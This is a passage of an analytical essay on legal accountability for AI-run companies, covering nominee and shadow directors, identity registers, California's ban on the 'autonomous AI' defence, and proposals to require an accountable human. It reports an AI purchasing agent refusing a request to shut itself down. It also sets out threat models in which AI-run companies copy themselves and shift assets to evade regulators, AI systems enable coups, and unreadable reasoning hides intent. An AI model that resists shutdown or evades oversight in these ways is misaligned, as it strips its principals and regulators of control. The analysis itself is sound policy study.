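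British law holds the nominee responsible. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who simply obeys instructions generally breaks the law. A director who does nothing may have to pay for the resulting losses. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), a managing director stole from his family's finance company while his two sisters sat on the board and paid no attention. The Court of Appeal held the sisters liable for losses they could have prevented by doing their job.

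Under section 251 of the Act, someone whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director", and many of a director's duties apply to that person. An AI system cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person. A claimant might try to treat the software's supplier as one, but the supplier would reply that it sold a product and never told the board what to do. If nobody else was directing the company, the human on the board would be the only director left to sue.

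Owners who hire nominee directors often ask them to sign an undated letter of resignation in advance, so that the owner can remove them as soon as they hesitate. Although an AI system cannot demand such a letter itself, a shareholder who wants the board to follow the system can.

### Influence that moves with reliance

A nominee usually obeys because someone pays them to. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without anyone giving an order or intending that result.

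They argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials, workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on these institutions by striking, refusing to serve or taking their money elsewhere, as well as by voting. If AI systems do more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Competition speeds this up, because a company that keeps slower human staff may lose business to one that does not. All of this can happen without any change to elections or job titles.

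Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace people. The danger does not require a hostile AI system or a sudden technical leap.

Suppose a city has 40 planning officers who assess applications for new buildings. It buys an AI system that drafts the assessments, and the officers check them. The drafts are good, so the city replaces few of the officers who retire. Ten years later it has three, each approving 60 assessments a day, and none of them has ever written one from scratch. The head of planning can still legally reject any draft. But approving a draft takes a few minutes, while rejecting one means writing a new assessment, which takes days and which nobody there knows how to do. The officers have lost most of their influence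 over what gets built in the city, although nobody decided to take it from them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and another like it, points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stalled, or a scandal over a collapsed building led the city to hire planners again, the process could stop or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can prevent this loss of influence, but think it would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new research.

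Relying on something also does not by itself give it power. The city depends on its electricity supplier, but the supplier has no say over planning. The AI system is different because its output contains judgments, such as how much shade a tower may cast on a school. Whoever can change those judgments gains the influence the officers lose. That could be the software company or the mayor's office, and is not necessarily the AI system.

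### Officials who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that one leader could control the AI systems that replace officials. They argue that people who seize power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom can refuse. A leader with AI systems that did this work and obeyed only that leader would no longer need to persuade anyone.

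South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024 shows why such cooperation matters. President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to the National Assembly, but its members still met and voted to end martial law. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. His troops did not do so. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

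A human office-holder can refuse, resign in public, give evidence and go to prison, whereas software can only refuse. Lichtenberg recounts that when Fortune journalists tested a purchasing agent from Andon Labs, it refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. It also refused when one of them asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. That may have been correct, since the journalists had no obvious right to switch it off, but an owner making the same request would want it to comply.

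An AI system's refusal also lasts only as long as the people who control the system allow. If a general refuses an order, the president has to find another who will obey, and the dismissed general may talk to the newspapers, whereas if an AI system refuses, the president might have engineers change its instructions. Logs of the system's activity could in principle be better evidence than a general's memory, if the people under investigation cannot delete them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers and governments to make sure that AI systems obey the law and will not help anyone, even a head of state, seize power.

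The best reason for keeping humans in post even when they approve nearly everything is that they can refuse a plainly wrong order. An officer who signs 10,000 lawful orders without much thought but refuses the one to fire on a crowd is worth having. The experiments on wrong AI advice have limited bearing here, because they tested whether people notice a mistake, and an order to arrest the opposition is easy to recognize as wrong.

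The argument supports having many humans more than having one at the top. A prime minister who replaced 500 procurement officers with a system like Diella would remove 500 people who might have exposed a rigged tender. Rules that reserve ministries and directorships for humans do not protect the officers' jobs.

### When sign-off has changed the result

People sometimes overrule machines, even at great risk. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. His reasons came from outside the system he was checking. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system.

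The strongest evidence from ordinary work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in a 2020 study that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. The study covered one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the habit of checking might fade.

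Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on when they see the AI system's advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before reaching their own view. An employer could therefore ask reviewers to record a decision before showing them the AI system's, although this would lose much of the time the software saves.

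Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without losing their jobs. Day said that Cigna threatened to fire her for working too slowly. A Cigna doctor who opened every file in a PxDx batch would have fallen behind colleagues who signed off without opening them.

An insurer could check such a program with less work by having doctors decide a random sample of claims without seeing its answers. If Cigna's doctors had done this for one in 50 of the 300,000 claims, at four minutes each, they would have spent 400 hours and left the other 294,000 files unopened. Cigna would have learned roughly how often PxDx was wrong, and could have stopped using it for the tests where it did badly.

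## Rules that attach responsibility to a human in control

A reviewer who never disagrees with the software contributes little beyond a signature. Some rules avoid this problem by disregarding titles. They apply to whoever actually controls a company, or bar people who used an AI system from blaming it.

One example shows how far each rule reaches. Pellow Ltd, a British company, imports electric bicycles. For two years its only director, Cole, has followed every instruction from an AI system, which picks the suppliers, sets the prices and decides which invoices to pay. Reeve owns all the shares but holds no post at Pellow. He hired Cole, rented the system from a software company and wrote the system's goals.

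Cole is the easiest of them to hold responsible, because she has given up the independent judgment that British law requires of directors. The law firm WilmerHale's note *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026) explains that AI neither creates new duties for directors nor changes the existing ones. Australian law leads to much the same result. In his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales pointed out that directors can delegate their powers only to persons, which AI systems are not. He thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation could rely on the rule protecting honest business judgments.

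But Cole may have no money, and she did not design the arrangement. A claimant would rather reach Reeve or the software company.

### Shadow directors

Reeve might be liable as a shadow director even though he holds no post. Under section 251 of the Companies Act, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, he is one if Pellow's directors are "accustomed to act" on his directions or instructions. The definition dates from a 1917 Act, according to Witney, who has written on shadow directors' duties. According to Company Law Club's *Shadow directors*, it lets courts reach people who appoint others as a front. If the company becomes insolvent, a liquidator can also ask a court to make a shadow director contribute to its debts for letting it keep trading when there was no reasonable hope of saving it.

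AI systems cannot be shadow directors, but HMRC's *Entitlement to National Minimum Wage*, from a manual for tax officials, confirms that companies can. Britain's planned restriction on corporate directors would not change this, because a company that could not validly be a director could still be liable as a shadow director.

In the leading case, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, the Court of Appeal read the definition broadly. Lord Justice Morritt held in 2000 that its purpose is to identify people other than professional advisers who have "real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". That influence need not cover everything the company does. Advice can count as a direction, and a claimant need not prove that the directors acted mechanically or gave up their own judgment. Reeve therefore could not avoid the definition by showing that Cole read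 each of the system's messages and found it sensible.

The result depends mostly on who is behind the software.

| Who is behind the AI system | Is that person a shadow director? |
|---|---|
| Reeve, who writes its goals and expects Cole to follow it | Probably |
| A parent company that runs one system for all its subsidiaries | Not for the purposes of the general duties, if the only ground is that the subsidiary's directors follow its instructions |
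| A consultant who uses the system to give Pellow professional advice | Not on the strength of that advice alone |
| A software company that rents the same system to thousands of customers | Uncertain, but probably not |
| Cole, who set it up herself | No, but she is already the director |

Even Reeve has an argument if he told the system only to maximise profit and it told Cole to stop paying a supplier. He could say that he never mentioned the supplier and that every shareholder wants a profit. A claimant would answer that Reeve chose to pass his wishes to Cole through the system and knew that she obeyed it. The claimant's case would be much stronger if Reeve had kept adjusting the system's instructions than if he had written one sentence two years earlier.

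The software company could not rely entirely on the argument that it only sold a product. Morritt held that a court judges objectively whether a communication is a direction, so a claimant need not prove that the giver expected anyone to follow it. The claimant would still have to show that the system's message counted as the software company's own. If such messages did count, the maker of any accounting program that prompts users to chase unpaid bills might be a shadow director of its customers, and a court would probably avoid that result. A supplier whose staff tuned the system for Pellow and watched its decisions would be at greater risk of being found a shadow director.

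Bell left open whether the AI provider, the company using the system, or both should be liable. The answer might depend on whether the system is public, with data and algorithms controlled by the provider, or closed and configurable by the customer. Many providers are also based abroad, which would make them harder to sue. Bell also asked why an AI bot with real influence should escape the standards expected of directors, but acknowledged that it is unclear how something without legal personality could answer for breaking them.

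If Reeve died and his heirs never touched the system, there might be nobody giving directions in the legal sense, and a claimant would have only Cole left.

### Identity checks in Britain

Until recently, someone could register a British company with a director who did not exist. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, as have people registering as having significant control, which usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. CMS's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* explains that existing directors and controllers had a further 12 months to do so, a period that has now ended.

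According to Menzies (2025), in *Companies House approach to enforcement of identity verification compliance*, a person can verify their identity on a government website or through an authorised firm. They then receive a personal code that links them to their roles in every company on the register. Acting as a director without verifying is an offence.

Cole passes this test because she is a real person, and Reeve passes it as the owner of all the shares. The check confirms that both exist, but not which of them, if either, makes Pellow's decisions. If Reeve had put the shares in Cole's name but kept writing the system's goals, the law might still treat him as a person with significant control, since actual influence can be enough. But the register would show him only if somebody reported him. Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* argues that the reform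 has improved the information about people on the register but done almost nothing about those missing from it.

The code should still help expose directors who lend their names to many companies. If Cole were the only director of 400 companies, all following the same AI system, officials who looked at one could use her code to find the other 399. Nominee directors in the 1990s had no such link between their appointments. A controller could respond by hiring 400 different people, but that would cost more and leave more people who might reveal the arrangement.

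### Whom an American company must name

If Pellow were instead a Delaware corporation, with Cole as its only director and president and Reeve as its only stockholder, American law would for a short time have applied a better test than the British register does. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, most small companies had to report their *beneficial owners* to the Treasury. These were individuals who owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it, including through strong influence over important decisions. Pellow would have had to report Reeve even if he had owned no shares, as long as he directed its decisions through the software. Someone who acted only as another individual's nominee did not count as a beneficial owner.

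The Treasury expected more than 30 million companies to report. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business in a state, and those no longer had to report owners who were Americans. A company formed abroad to be run by software would therefore have to report a foreign controller if it registered in Ohio, but a Delaware company run by the same software would not.

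A company needs an Employer Identification Number to hire staff and usually to open a bank account. To get one from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), it must name a *responsible party*. Since 2019 the responsible party has had to be a human being, unless the applicant is a government body. The IRS defines the responsible party as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, or who exercises ultimate effective control over it, and does not accept nominees. Pellow should therefore name Reeve rather than Cole.

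Whoever signs the application swears that it is true, but the tax service does not investigate who is in control. It mainly needs someone to write to about unpaid tax. A company must report a new responsible party within 60 days, but once the founder of Bayern's company without members had left, no human would fit the definition and the company would have no one to name on the form. The company could still use its number, which would remain valid.

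A bank is harder to satisfy, because it can refuse to open an account. Under a Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, American banks have to identify the individuals who own 25 per cent or more of a company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. The second requirement applies even if nobody owns a quarter of the company. Pellow could name Reeve as owner and its president, Cole, as manager, since the rule covers presidents. The bank can generally rely on the company's own statement unless it knows of a reason to doubt it.

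British banks must also look for whoever ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, and may not rely only on the public register. If they have tried everything and found nobody, they can treat the senior person responsible for managing the company as its beneficial owner. Without Reeve, that person at Pellow would be Cole.

A company with no humans would fail the bank's checks because it could not name a manager, but a company with one obedient human would pass. The checks are good at ensuring that a company has a human manager but poor at detecting that the manager is taking orders from software. If a bank noticed Pellow paying invoices at three in the morning, seconds after they arrived, it would learn only that the company used automation, as most companies do.

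### California's rule against blaming the AI

A defendant may argue that its software acted on its own. Air Canada tried a version of this argument after a chatbot on its website gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about fares. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

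The law is narrower than its supporters' language may suggest. Suppose Pellow sells bicycles in Sacramento, and Pellow's AI system switches to a cheaper brake supplier that failed a safety test. Cole approves the order, the brakes fail, and the rider sues Pellow, Cole and the software company. The law probably covers all three, since the software company developed the system, Pellow used it, and Cole arguably did too. None of them can avoid liability by saying that the system made the choice alone.

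The rider still has to show why the defendants are liable. Under California's general rule, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Under the new law, defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was more at fault. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify this, according to the California Legislature (2025).

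Defendants cannot rely on the argument that the AI acted on its own, but they may be able to make the closely related argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A sensible court would treat the software's independence as irrelevant in itself and ask what each defendant knew or should have checked. Logs might show that the system had ignored safety tests before, which would make the brake order foreseeable. Cole's habit of approving everything would probably hurt her too, because her failure to check would be a poor excuse for missing a problem.

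Mondaq's legal commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defence "narrow but targeted" and notes that some developers had tried the defence. English law may not need an equivalent ban. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers unintended harm, and because an AI system cannot be liable in English law, a defendant cannot shift liability to it.

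Assembly Bill 316 applies to defendants whether or not they held a post or officially made the decision, so it is harder to evade than a rule about directors. But it would do little for the rider if Pellow were a company with no owner, no human director and no money.

### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the working paper *The Rights Monster* in November (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and would not have the right kind of consciousness for human rights even if they were. They also discuss companies that software runs with no human in charge, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, and think these could be much worse than insolvent.

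Companies already have legal rights, including the right to spend money on American elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that an AI system running a company "inherits all those rights too". This overstates the law, because the rights belong to the company and an owner could replace the software. The claim is much closer to the truth for a company without an owner, since nobody inside it would be entitled to stop the AI system from using those rights.

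*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, whose law already allows organisations managed by algorithms, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the whole group files court challenges at once. It moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This resembles a *Sybil attack* in computer security, in which one person pretends to be many users, except that each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

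Copying can make fines a weaker deterrent. Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $3 million, with a 20 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so the company gains $1 million on average. A human manager might still refuse, because they could go to prison. If the company can also move all but $1 million to its sister companies before it is fined, the expected cost falls to $200,000. A bigger fine would then make no difference, because the regulator could collect only the remaining $1 million.

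The economist Claudio Zucca wrote about human owners who split a business among many companies to limit their losses. The companies Hoel and Aguirre describe would have no owner to protect, and would use the same cheap registration to outlast anyone pursuing them.

The comparison with human managers probably overstates how accountable they are, because executives seldom go to prison for their companies' offences. A person who set up an M-corp to commit crimes could also be prosecuted, if the police could find them. The copies would need human help to pass the Marshall Islands' identity checks, though one dishonest helper might register many before anyone noticed the pattern.

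Alexander and Simon regard the problem of an off-switch as already solved for companies run by AI, because companies are creations of the state and a government can dissolve one without having to justify overriding a human right. This argument answers a question about rights, but it is less helpful to a regulator who dissolves a company and then finds its money in other companies, particularly if a different country created them.

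Prosecutors would also have difficulty proving what an M-corp intended. It would have no employees whose knowledge could count as the company's, so they would have to look for its intentions in its reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. The volume may be manageable, because investigators can search the logs with software. Unreadable reasoning would be a more serious obstacle. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read, and searching such logs would turn up no plain statements of intent.

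### One accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre's main proposal is to require every company formed or operating in a country to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor through an identifier, like a car's number plate. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for the harm those agents cause.

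The law would have to define "really controls". At Pellow, Cole has the power to control the system because she can cancel the subscription tomorrow, but she has never used that power. Pellow would already comply with a test based only on power. A test based on practice, like the one in the law on shadow directors, would identify Reeve as the person in control. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a named human who can stop the system and also making liable anyone else whose directions the company follows, though neither rule would ensure that Cole paid attention.

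A register of agents has a similar weakness, since Pellow would enter Cole as the supervisor. It would be more useful against software that nobody admits to owning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which focuses on Australia, proposes a register that would record, when an agent is created, which legal person made it and what authority that person gave it. An unregistered copy would then have no valid credential to show at a checkpoint. The proposal cites existing checks, including those for registering a company, verifying a director and identifying a bank's customer.

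According to the proposal, a copying agent could still run on a device whose chip contains enforcement features, because those features would not stop it from using the processor. The register would keep such software out of ordinary commerce but would not stop it from running. The proposal also favours registration from the start, because every unregistered agent already in use makes the register less complete. AI agents are now widely used, so most countries have missed the easiest time to start.

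The copying scenario is a problem for Salib and Goldstein (2026), who want AI systems to own property so that they have something to lose. A fine would not deter a system that could first move its money to a sister company. Salib and Goldstein could reply that a law can grant rights on condition that the system stays identifiable, which would make the register part of their scheme rather than an alternative to it.

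### People paid to take the blame

Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to be the accountable human. Britain's experience with nominee directors suggests that plenty of people would take the role. An M-corp could advertise the position at $500 a month and might attract people with little to lose from a lawsuit.

Harsher liability would mostly deter people with savings, leaving the job to those who could not pay a victim. Requiring insurance would help more, because an insurer that had to pay for the brakes would want to know whether Cole read the orders, and could charge more or refuse cover if she did not. Insurance would work badly for crimes and very large losses, which insurers usually exclude or cap.

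Governments could also limit how many companies one person may answer for. The British personal code would make such a limit enforceable, at least for directors. A limit of five would not affect Pellow, but a group of 2,000 copies with one company each would have to find 400 people. Some of those people would have second thoughts or talk to a journalist, and the payments to each of them would leave a record.

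An investigator's best prospect is to follow the payments. If Reeve pays Cole, the payments lead to a human who gives the orders, and the existing law on shadow directors can apply to him. If the company pays her on the software's own instructions, the payments lead back to the software, and Cole would be the only person responsible. That is fair if she understood what she had agreed to, but much less so if she thought she had taken an administrative job.

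### Companies formed abroad

They also concede that they do not know how far one country could go in restricting companies formed in another. In the United States, the internal affairs doctrine would be an obstacle to a company-law rule requiring such companies to have human managers. A country has more freedom to set conditions for doing business in its own territory. Britain already does this by requiring identity checks for directors of overseas companies that have a British establishment, according to Mondaq's *Company administration mandatory identity verification requirements now in force*. A company that only sells through a website may have no British establishment, in which case the checks would not apply.

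Hoel and Aguirre suggest working through banks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering that more than 200 countries and territories have committed to. It can put a country with weak controls on a public list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with that country. If the standards required every corporate customer to have a human in real control, an M-corp from the Marshall Islands would struggle to open an account in London or New York, whatever its home law allowed.

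This is the most practical of their proposals, partly because it requires little that is new. The standards already tell banks to identify the humans who ultimately own or control a customer, and to turn the customer away if they cannot complete their checks. The standards also require countries to limit the misuse of nominee directors, for example by making them disclose whom they act for. An update would mainly have to make clear that banks must ask further if the answer is "following an AI system".

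It would still reach only companies that deal with banks. An M-corp that bought computing power and sold online services for cryptocurrency might never need a bank account, although it would need one, or a partner with one, to rent a warehouse or pay staff in dollars. Countries also usually have years to bring their laws into line with the standards, while a program can form a company in an afternoon. Pellow would meet every requirement as soon as the new rules took effect, because it has a British director, a verified owner and an ordinary bank account.
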